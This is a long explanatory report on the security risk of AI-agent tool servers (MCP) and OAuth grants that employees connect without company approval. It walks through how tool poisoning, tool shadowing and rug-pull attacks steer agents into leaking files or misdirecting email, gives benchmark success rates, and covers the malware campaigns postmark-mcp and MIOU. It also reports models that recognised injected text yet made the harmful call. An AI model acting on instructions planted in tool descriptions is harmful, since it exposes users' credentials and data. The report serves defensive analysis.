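# The Supply-Chain Risk of AI Connectors That Employees Install Without Approval

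## How an employee connects an AI agent to company data

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that also takes actions by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, run a database query or open a file. Some companies plan and review the connections between agents and their systems. Employees also connect agents to the company's mail, files, code and databases on their own, because current software lets them do it in a few minutes.

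The client is the application in which the agent runs, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. A tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent. Many tool servers are small scripts on an employee's laptop. Each tool comes with a tool description, which is text given to the model that explains what the tool does and how to call it. Most clients and tool servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Technical accounts such as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) divide the client into a "host", which the user sees, and a "client" inside it that handles the protocol. In everyday use, "client" refers to both.

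### Origin and spread of MCP

Before MCP, developers wrote a separate adapter for each model and system they wanted to connect. Connecting ten models to fifty systems could take five hundred adapters. With a shared standard, it takes sixty, one for each model and each system. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the project to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released the result as open source on 25 November 2024. The early specification had no standard way for a server to check who was calling it. The maintainers added authorization in March 2025, along with fuller support for servers on other people's machines, but authorization remained optional, as Errico and colleagues point out.

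In December 2025, Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with Block and OpenAI. The current specification is version 2026-07-28, and the maintainers are aiming to release the next one on 30 March 2027.

MCP has spread quickly by several measures. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, at more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million a year later. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public servers and lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the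 protocol. Anthropic's own directory for Claude held just over 75 connectors at the time. By July 2026, it held over 950, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Actual use is harder to see from outside. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, a growth figure without an absolute volume. A practitioner quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, described the median MCP user as someone who wants to reach the company's own data warehouse, and many such users are business staff who need reports and have never worked as developers.

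### One request, from the client to the data and back

In a hypothetical case, a support engineer at a software company spends much of the day copying details between customers' tickets and a work mailbox. The company provides a desktop AI assistant. The engineer finds a free email tool server online from an unfamiliar developer, adds it to the assistant's settings and gives it a token for the mailbox. A token is a string that proves a login or a permission, and whoever holds it can usually use it. The engineer then connects the ticket database through a second, hosted tool server by signing in through the browser. Both connections take a few minutes to set up. The engineer asks the assistant to find every customer still waiting for news about last week's outage and send each one an update.

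The client first starts the email server on the laptop and contacts the ticket server over the internet. Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake and then maintained a session, and many published explanations still describe this. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release removed both. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version, the client's identity and the features the client supports. A client can request a server's capabilities before sending anything else, but it doesn't have to.

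Next the client requests each server's list of tools. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification gives the main parts of an entry: a unique name, an optional display title, a description, optional icons and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool expects. The email server might offer one tool for searching messages and another for sending them. The server's developer writes all of this text. A server can later offer different tools, and under the current version of the specification it can state how long the client may reuse a saved copy of the list.

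The client then adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its next output. The context also contains the engineer's request and the descriptions from every other connected server, because the client merges all the descriptions into one list. It does not ordinarily include the server's code, so the model relies on the description to determine what a tool does. An attacker might therefore hide instructions in a description, a technique called tool poisoning.

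The model then picks a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without the user naming them. The model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, such as a search of open tickets for the word "outage". The model has no direct connection to the database. The client reads the request and determines whether to forward it.

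At this point a person can step in. Under the specification, someone "should" always be able to refuse a call, but this is a recommendation, and a client can conform without following it. According to the Model Context Protocol project's setup guide, Claude Desktop asks for explicit permission for each action. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, report that human approval is the primary defence against harmful agent actions and often the only one. It depends on the engineer reading the dialog box, which may have appeared dozens of times that day. A server can also pause during a call to ask for confirmation, for instance before a query that would delete data. This is useful if the server is well-meaning, but it doesn't protect against a hostile one because the server's author decides when to ask.

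Once the client sends the call, the server runs its code and contacts the ticket database or the mailbox with the engineer's credentials. In *MCP Can Be RCE for You and Me*, Mogull (2025) writes that the model interacts with the application as if it were the user who set up the server. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands on a machine from elsewhere.) Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, adds that the agent can do no more damage than the user could. A support engineer's access may still allow a lot of damage. Errico and colleagues give almost the same example, of an employee who installs a server to help with support tickets and may not realise that the agent can now read all of them, including any in which an attacker has planted instructions.

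The client adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers or calls another tool. Here it would probably take the names from the tickets and call the email tool once per customer. The context now contains text written by customers alongside the engineer's request. If the model runs in its vendor's data centre, as the models behind most desktop assistants do, the ticket text has also left the company's machines, even if the tool server runs on the laptop.

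In an ordinary integration between two systems, engineers read the specifications, decide which data will move and in what order, and write code that a reviewer can inspect in advance. Errico and colleagues argue that nobody can fix an agent's exact sequence of calls beforehand, because the model chooses each step based on the last result. A reviewer can approve a set of tools and limit what they reach, but can't review the agent's path in advance. Errico and both colleagues work for companies that sell security or compliance products, one of them for an MCP vendor, but their argument follows from how agents work and doesn't depend on trusting them.

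### Three routes, and who holds the key

The engineer used two kinds of tool server, but could have gotten much the same help by giving an outside AI service permission to work directly in the mailbox. This permission is called an OAuth grant, after the web standard that defines it. The three routes can look alike to the employee, but they leave code and credentials in different places.

| Route | Whose machine runs the connector's code | Who holds the credential | Company review it can bypass |
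|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | The employee's | The employee's machine, often in a settings file | Approval of new software; security review of an integration |
| Remote tool server | The server operator's | The client or its vendor; often the operator too, for the system behind the server | Assessment of the operator as a supplier; checks on office network traffic |
| OAuth grant to an outside AI service | The AI service's | The AI service | Purchasing, supplier assessment and data-protection review |

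A local server starts from a short entry in a configuration file. Mogull describes adding one to a file in the home directory. The entry names a command, which the client runs as a separate process under the employee's account. The command often downloads a package from a public software repository first, so the code may come from a stranger and arrive without an installer or a request for an administrator's password. The entry can also hold the token in plain text. The process can usually read whatever the employee's account can read, which may be much more than the mailbox the engineer had in mind. However, a company that manages its laptops can look for these files, because they are in known locations.

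An employee who connects to a remote server doesn't have to run a package. In Anthropic's coding tool, for example, the user registers a web address, and Anthropic notes that some servers also require a browser sign-in. The server's operator can change its code at any time without the employee doing anything. The traffic may also bypass the employee's laptop. According to drio's *How to Set Up MCP in Claude Desktop*, Claude reaches custom remote connectors from Anthropic's cloud, so a monitor on the office network may detect the employee's connection to the AI assistant but not the assistant's connection to the server. The token for that server must also be available in the cloud. If a different company runs the ticket database, the server's operator needs its own access to it, which may involve a second credential.

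The OAuth route needs no tool server. Suppose the engineer signs up for an AI service that sorts mail and drafts replies. The service sends the browser to the mail provider's sign-in page, which lists the permissions requested, called scopes, such as reading or sending messages. When the engineer clicks "allow", the provider issues tokens to the service, which never sees the password. The service usually gets a short-lived token for access and a longer-lived one for obtaining replacements. It can then read the mailbox from its own machines, even when the engineer's laptop is off, until the tokens expire or somebody revokes the grant. An administrator can often require approval for such requests. Where the company leaves the choice to users, one click on a consent screen replaces the supplier assessment, and a thief who breaks into the AI service may find tokens for many customers. A grant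 to an outside AI tool was involved in the breach of the web-hosting company Vercel.

Remote tool servers also commonly use OAuth for sign-in, but they only add new tools to an agent that stays in a client the company may already have approved. An OAuth grant to an AI service can instead bring in a new agent, run by a new supplier, with direct access to the account.

### What "unsanctioned" means

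*Shadow IT* is the older term for software, devices and online services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. *Shadow AI* is the equivalent term for AI tools, and some security companies now call unapproved tool servers *shadow MCP*. An unsanctioned connector is any link between an agent and company systems, made by any of the three routes, that the organisation's IT or security staff have not reviewed.

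Mogull dislikes the first two terms. He argues that people pick unofficial tools to get their work done, often because the company offered no official tool or a poor one. But he thinks the word "shadow" is fair for MCP servers, which can be a "straight line" from a model on the web into internal applications.

Under this definition, approval means review by the company. The engineer approved the email server by adding it and approved each message by clicking. But the security team doesn't learn that a connector is in use from an employee's consent or from a listing in a client vendor's directory. A sanctioned connection might use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers declared stable in June 2026. With it, an administrator approves a connector once, through the system that already handles staff logins, and employees receive access according to their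 group.

A connector is "unsanctioned" if the company hasn't approved it and "malicious" if someone means it to do harm, and it can be either one without the other. Mogull notes that developers now make tool servers by giving a model some documentation and asking it to write one. A script that a developer makes this way to look up order numbers for their own use is unsanctioned but not malicious, although it may contain a serious bug. A security team can also review and approve a server, then find that its author has hidden malicious code in a later update. A count of unsanctioned connectors therefore isn't a count of attacks.

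The missing review matters even if the connector is harmless when installed. If the free email server is later found to have been copying messages to its author, a company that approved it will have a record of who runs it and which tokens to revoke. The support engineer's company would first have to discover that anyone had installed it.

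## How a tool description can steer an agent

The support engineer's assistant loads the email server's tool descriptions into the model's context before the model reads any tickets. The descriptions are ordinary text, and MCP cannot distinguish a tool's documentation from instructions to the model. If the mail-search tool's description includes an instruction to open an unrelated file first, the model may treat that step as part of using the tool correctly.

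Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that the protocol does not limit a description's length or content. The short texts that explain each input field reach the model the same way and can also carry instructions.

The engineer will probably read none of this. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compared four clients (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). A client's list of servers may show full descriptions, or only each server's name, connection status and on-off switch. When a tool runs, all but Cline show a short summary by default and collapse the inputs and result. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients and found that five did not check descriptions before passing them to the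 model.

### Forms of tool poisoning

In the simplest form, the instruction is in the description of the tool the user is about to use. Li and Gao built a calculator tool whose description listed the contents of a private key file as a required extra input. When a user asked for a sum, the model read the file with the client's own file-reading tool and passed the contents to the calculator. The calculator's code did nothing unusual with its inputs, so a reviewer who read only the code would have found little to object to.

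A description can also change how the model uses a tool from a different server, which security researchers call tool shadowing. This is possible because the client merges every server's descriptions into one list. Suppose the engineer has a legitimate email server but also adds a weather server whose tool description contains a rule about where outgoing mail should go. The model may then call the email tool with the wrong address. The weather tool never runs, and in a client that shows only summaries, the engineer sees a message that the email was sent. Any connected server can therefore affect how the agent uses all the others, including those the company has reviewed.

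Other descriptions contain no command but make the model prefer one tool over its competitors. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes tools whose descriptions call them the recommended option, and tools that take an existing tool's name and have descriptions calling the original obsolete. An attacker gains from this because the preferred tool receives the user's data. This form is the hardest to define as an attack, since an honest developer also wants the model to pick their tool and may write the description to encourage that.

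Instructions can also reach the model in the data that a tool returns. One of the engineer's customers could write a ticket containing instructions for the assistant, and the model would read them after a legitimate ticket server fetched the ticket. In tool poisoning, the instructions are in the tool's description, which comes from the server's developer and is present from the start of every request. Returned text can come from anyone able to file a ticket or send an email, and it affects the model only after a tool fetches it. Checking every tool description would therefore not protect a company from malicious tickets.

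A hostile server can steer an agent through a tool's error messages as well as its description. Li and Gao wrote a tool that failed on purpose and returned an error message asking for additional information. In their tests, this worked more often overall than a poisoned description, and the clients did not show the message to the user.

### Disclosure and the first measurements

The security company Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning on 6 April 2025, a little over four months after the release of MCP. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the company demonstrated the attack by using instructions in a tool's description to make Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. Guo and colleagues also credit the company with describing tool shadowing and the "rug pull", in which a server becomes malicious after users have begun to trust it. Researchers had already described the general technique of planting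 instructions in material that a model will read, known as indirect prompt injection, in 2023.

Invariant Labs had shown that the attack was possible, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it succeeds. The researchers took 45 working public servers with 353 tools and used language models to help write test cases, which they then checked by hand. The paper gives the total as 1,348 cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. Each case pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned description into the model's prompt next to the real server's tools, gave the model the request and recorded the call it produced. They counted a success only when the model called a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. The test stopped at the model's output, so it does not show whether any data would have left a machine.

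Across 20 model settings, the attack's success rate averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable: GPT-3.5-turbo followed the planted instruction in 14.9% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 61.8%. Switching on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to better instruction-following, which also makes a model useful as an agent.

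The models rarely refused explicitly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text and carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark scores this as a failed attack because the call is easier to notice, though it is hardly safe for the user.

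Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks that changed one input of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Attacks that made the model take an unrelated action succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and in 26.7% when a different request triggered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for the model to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted.

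Wang and colleagues also tested whether attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of instructions hidden in tool output, would work in tool descriptions. The success rate fell to 0.1% for Qwen3-8b with reasoning and 0.0% without. They hypothesize that tool output is the newest text in the context and looks relevant to the current task, while a description is one of many that are always present, and a bare command there has nothing to connect it to the user's request. Even if they are wrong about the cause, the drop is large enough to show that a model's score on one channel is a poor guide to its behaviour on the other.

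Guo and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks with far fewer repetitions. Their toolkit covers 31 types, and they ran each attack ten times. Shadowing succeeded in 80% of runs against a weather tool and 70% against a web-fetching tool. Replacing a tool with one of the same name whose description called the original obsolete succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs across four tools. Wording intended to make the model prefer a tool succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs. With ten runs, a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from under 50% to well over 90%, so the differences between these attacks mean little.

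Li and Gao ran each test five times, which they say was to establish feasibility, not to estimate rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the planted instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning and followed them anyway. Claude Desktop sometimes showed a message that it could not respond to the request, but in some of those cases it still ran the tool.

### Results on newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the monitoring-software company Dynatrace, ran the largest test of more recent models on 22–24 July 2026. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software setups for building agents. The setups were 11 agent frameworks (libraries that sit between the model and its tools) and OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. Each run connected an agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, with a fake secret planted in a folder. The agents made real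 tool calls, and a separate web server recorded any request that arrived at the attacker's address.

Overall, 22.9% of the valid runs counted as successful attacks. The variation between models was enormous:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
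| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

"Successful" covers several outcomes. The secret verifiably reached the recording server in 255 runs, about 3% of the valid total. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. In most of the remaining 1,371 successes, the agent either called the malicious server's own tools, which logged the call and sent nothing on, or opened the planted file. The 22.9% success rate therefore measures how often agents acted on the planted text, and it is well above the rate of proven theft. It doesn't necessarily overstate the danger, however, because a real attacker's tool would keep whatever data it received.

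These figures cannot be compared with those from MCPTox because the scenarios, prompts and definition of success all changed. The fall in the worst score from 72.8% to 49.7% therefore does not measure progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the July test, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A model can also score low under this method because it rarely completes the necessary tool calls, rather than because it resists the attack.

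Comparisons within the July test are more reliable because every model faced the same scenarios. Anthropic's newest models in the test all had attack success rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 also issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, which is direct evidence that it recognised the attacks. MCPTox had found almost no such refusals from any model. However, newer models are not always safer. The attack success rate was 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% for Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

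*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports broadly similar results from a smaller test of WebMCP, a related proposal that lets web pages offer tools to agents. It compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that depended on the wording of a description succeeded less often on average against the newer models in three conditions, and equally often in two. In one condition, the rate fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on average, which suggests that a more careful model helps only where the attack depends on persuading it.

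Researchers disagree about how much the software around the model contributes. Shaikh and Montaruli found that nine of their twelve configurations had almost the same overall success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%, and that none deliberately inspected descriptions. The framework Pydantic AI scored 16.6%, largely because it rejects two tools with the same name. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, since the same model behaved differently in different clients. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six of their seven clients, so their test can show that the client matters but not whether it matters more than the model. They also tested finished applications, which have their own prompts and dialog boxes, while Shaikh and Montaruli tested the libraries developers use to build such applications.

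### Poisoned descriptions in public servers

Laboratory tests begin with a malicious server already connected, so they don't measure how often an employee would come across one. Three studies of public servers appear to give very different answers to that question. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned source code for servers in the official MCP registry. Li and Gao collected servers from six other catalogues in mid-2025. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers.

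| Study | What it checked for poisoning | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code for 14,353 servers | A match with one of four patterns for overt instructions | 0 |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four of the six catalogues | Suspicious phrases or attention-grabbing labels | 18 servers |
| Hasan and colleagues | A "representative subset" of the 1,899 servers | A warning from the scanner mcp-scan | 5.5% |

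The 5.5% figure depends on a broad definition. Hasan and colleagues use "tool poisoning" for cases in which someone manipulates a model into using tools from a vulnerable server. In their example, an attacker manipulates the model to exploit a server that can write files. A server built without malicious intent could fit that description if it has a powerful tool. The figure is also based on warnings from Invariant Labs' mcp-scan tool, and a warning doesn't establish that anyone meant harm. Later papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, repeat the 5.5% as the share of servers with tool poisoning, and readers could easily mistake it for a measure of attacks.

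Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers in all but ran the description check only on the four catalogues that link to code hosted elsewhere. Their program extracted tools from about 31,000 of those listings, so the 18 amount to roughly 0.06%, with some repositories counted more than once. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. In five cases the developer had written an instruction to call another tool, apparently without realising that this could cause trouble. One such instruction, in the description of an email-listing tool, was to mark messages as handled with a second tool. The developer may have meant it as a note about the workflow, but it has the same form as an attack.

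Kraishan searched 14,353 servers for text that overrides earlier instructions, conceals actions from the user, tells the model to read credential files or uses emphasis tags like those in published attacks. The search found none, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% at 95% confidence, or about four servers. That bound is probably too low, because the search for this kind of text relies on tool definitions recovered from source code, and the scanner recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 gives an upper bound of about 0.09%, which is still a very low rate for overt poisoning.

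Kraishan acknowledges that wording that avoids the patterns would escape. Shaikh and Montaruli built a pattern-based scanner from the recommended checks, and it rejected 20 of their own 45 scenarios. Attackers do not depend on the stock phrases that such filters look for. Adding such phrases in MCPTox raised the average success rate by only 2.0 or 2.6 percentage points. Some disguises make the attack fail, such as encoding instructions in unusual Unicode characters, which never succeeded in 209 attempts in the July 2026 test. The larger gap in the filters is plain language that reads like normal documentation, including wording that only makes a model prefer a tool.

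The two low counts are also limited because both studies read published code, and the operator of a remote server can send clients a description that appears in no public repository. Given both counts, an employee who picks a server from a public catalogue is unlikely to encounter a copy of the published demonstrations. The counts are much weaker evidence about the risk from an attacker who writes a server for one target and sends an employee the link.

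### Approval prompts as a defence

If the model follows a poisoned description, the client's approval prompt may be the last chance to stop the call. The four clients that Li and Gao examined ask the user to confirm each tool call by default. They also offer an automatic mode, which covers either every tool from every server or only the tools the user selects, depending on the client. With this mode on, the whole attack can run without the user seeing a prompt.

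A prompt also has to show the part of the call that has gone wrong. In a shadowing attack, the engineer would see an expected request to use the familiar email tool, with only the address wrong. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline display all the inputs but make the user scroll sideways to read long values. In their demonstration, stolen credentials were out of view past the edge of the dialog box. They also warn of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading after many similar prompts.

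Some harmful steps may not trigger a confirmation prompt. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, deleting a file and running code required confirmation, but reading a file and creating one did not. That choice makes sense if the aim is to prevent damage to the machine, but it doesn't protect against data theft, where the harmful step is reading. Clients have presumably changed since those tests.

The security company OX Security and Anthropic disagree about the option to approve a tool permanently. In September 2026, OX Security reported a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the older Haiku 3.5 model. In the test, described in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), a malicious server first asked for access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt.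 OX Security presented this as a security shortcoming. According to OX Security's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has granted the permission, and that the model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort measure and "not a security boundary".

Both positions are defensible. The software did what its documentation describes, and prompting again for each new file would defeat the purpose of "always allow". But the user granted that permission when the request involved a harmless file, and couldn't tell from it what the server would ask for next. The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that a stronger model might have refused the second request, but Anthropic's reply is a reason not to rely on such refusals, even from models that score well.

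Responsibility for the problem remains unsettled. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors about descriptions passing unchecked into the model's context, and the vendors rejected all five. For now, much of the protection depends on which model the employee uses and how carefully they read each prompt. The support engineer's company can still reduce the damage by limiting what the mailbox token permits. For example, an agent cannot use a read-only token to send a message to the wrong address, whatever the tool description contains.

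## Malicious servers and changes after installation

A read-only token restricts the support engineer's agent in the mailbox, but it doesn't restrict the email server on the laptop. A local tool server runs under the employee's account, so it can usually read saved browser data and connect to any machine the laptop can reach, even if the model never calls one of its tools. An attacker who persuades an employee to install a malicious server therefore doesn't need to deceive the model.

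Harmful code in a server can run when the employee installs it, when the client starts it or when the model calls a tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious software, describes a package whose harmful code ran at installation. Someone published it on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages, under almost the same name as GitHub's official tool server. Every installation sent out details of the machine, including its name, before any client had started the server. Approval prompts apply only to tool calls, so they can't stop code that runs during installation.

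### The postmark-mcp package

Harmful code can also get past a prompt that appears on time. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their own software, keeps the code for an official tool server on GitHub. Agents can use that server to send messages. In September 2025, an outside developer copied the code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address the publisher controlled. Koi describes the package as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

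The employee and the model had almost no way to notice the hidden recipient. The model chose a recipient, a subject and a text, and an approval prompt would have shown those correctly, but the server's code added the hidden recipient afterwards. The tool description did not have to change. Limiting the token's permissions would not have helped much either, because the server could not work without permission to send mail. The copies did leave a trace in mail logs, which Koi advised users to search for the publisher's domain.

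The package was clean for only two days, according to dates given by The Hacker News, a security news site. The developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and, after fifteen clean versions, released the first malicious one, 1.0.16, on 17 September. Koi instead presents the case as a long betrayal of trust, in which a tool can be legitimate for months and become part of a team's daily work before it becomes malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September, so a company that waited two weeks before installing anything new would have avoided it.

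The damage estimates also rest on assumptions. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, they would have sent the publisher between 3,000 and 15,000 messages daily. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. This is compatible with Koi's weekly figure, because the package was only 11 days old when OSV listed it and one busy week could account for nearly all of the total.

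The estimate of 300 organisations is much weaker. Some downloads were of clean versions, one company can download a package many times, and automated systems that copy or scan npm add to the count. Koi calls its calculation a guess and gives no data for the 20%. It did not publish a count of confirmed victims.

Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package, that its own service remained secure, and that it had not published its tool server on npm before the incident. An employee who looked for Postmark's server on npm would therefore have found the copy but no official package to compare it with.

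Koi asked the developer for an explanation but received no reply. The developer then deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but left existing copies running. An employee who had installed the server without telling anyone would have learned of the problem only by hearing the news and recognising the server's name.

### The MIOU campaign

In November 2026, the application-security company Apiiro reported two fake tool servers that offered to check users' points and eligibility on Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that a victim had to find one of the servers on GitHub, copy it to a computer and add it to a client such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. The malware launched as soon as the client started the server, without waiting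 for a tool call.

In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server installed the packages it needed, then fetched an encrypted file about 18 seconds after starting. That file contained a program that steals stored data. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) lists the program's targets as browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, a password manager and messaging applications, among others. A second program watched the clipboard and replaced any copied cryptocurrency address with one of the attackers' addresses. Neither program needed a planted instruction or a flaw in the client. The code ran before the model had chosen a tool, so even a model that resists every poisoned description would not have protected the user.

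The attackers, whose operation Apiiro calls MIOU, put considerable work into making their repositories easy to find. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make on GitHub, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Developers often judge a repository by how many stars other users have given it and how recently someone has worked on it. The attackers faked both. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code.

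Genuine stars would not have given a user much information either. In the census of the official MCP registry, Kraishan found virtually no correlation between a server's star count and the number of faults a scan detected in its code.

The clipboard program's 23 addresses received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, with the first payments in February. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The sum doesn't measure what the fake tool servers earned, because only two of MIOU's 36 live repositories were tool servers when Apiiro reported it. The others included trading bots and wallet tools. The sum also leaves out whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords and sessions, and Apiiro published no victim count. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November.

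MIOU published nothing through npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI. The employee copied the code straight from GitHub, so a company that checks packages from npm and PyPI would have missed it.

Other campaigns have used the same disguise. In February 2026, the AI-security company Straiker reported that attackers had cloned a server for Oura Ring health data, promoted the clone through fake GitHub accounts and placed it in public MCP registries. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as tool servers or AI skills (packaged instructions that teach an agent a task), and together these appeared more than 600 times in public AI catalogues. Island, which also sells security software, reports more than 14 million downloads for the whole operation, but the fake tool servers' share is unknown.

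These numbers are large compared with the handful of poisoned descriptions that researchers have found in public catalogues. The counts come from different places and methods, and known malware is easier to recognise than a cleverly worded description. Still, the published cases suggest that criminals have mostly used tool servers as a new disguise for ordinary malware. This lets them reuse existing programs, which work regardless of which model the victim runs.

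### Changes in the registry

A review before installation might catch a fake like MIOU's, but a reviewer could have read every line of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 and correctly found nothing wrong. Approval covers a server only as it was when reviewed. The text it sends, the code it runs or the systems it connects to can later change without notice, while its name and identifiers stay the same.

Kraishan measured such changes in the official registry by comparing successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Each registry entry contains a short description of the server, the packages a client should download and the web address of any remote version. Among those servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these three fields. Silent changes affected 40.6%, and 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote address to a different host.

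Many of the silent changes are less alarming than the term suggests. Every rewritten description counts, even if the developer only corrected a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. Kraishan also does not claim that the 370 moves were malicious and writes that "most are surely routine migrations". A company might have changed its hosting provider, for example. But a takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol does not notify a client that the host has changed. The 4.2% figure also understates how often remote servers move, because its denominator includes servers that run only locally and have no remote host to move.

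Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's automated scan of their code. This correlation doesn't show that rewriting a description makes a server less safe. Kraishan's explanation is that poorly run projects tend to have both frequent changes and more faults. A reviewer might reasonably treat silent changes as a reason to look more closely at the code, but not as evidence of a fault in it.

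A second study followed the same registry over time. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 saved copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, a period of 89 days in which it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entries at all. That seems to contradict Kraishan's result, but the two studies counted different things:

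| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Servers counted | 8,900 with more than one published version | 18,748 that appeared often enough to compare |
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 30 April to 28 July 2026 |
| What counts as a change | A different description, package or remote address | A difference in any field of the entry |
| Share that changed | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Kraishan left out servers with a single version, which cannot show a change under this method. Including them lowers the share that changed to about 21% of the registry, close to Bharti's figure. For an employee choosing a server from the registry, this lower range is the better guide to how often entries change.

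Bharti also shows that servers change more slowly than the daily rate suggests. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries differed from the day before. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. But when Bharti followed groups of servers for 30 days, only 11.9% had changed, because the same servers change repeatedly. The 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes. Descriptions changed even less often, on 3.3% of servers within 30 days.

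New entries changed most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. Kraishan similarly found that, among servers that changed at all, half had done so on the day they first appeared. An employee who installs a server soon after its release is therefore installing it when its entry is most likely to change.

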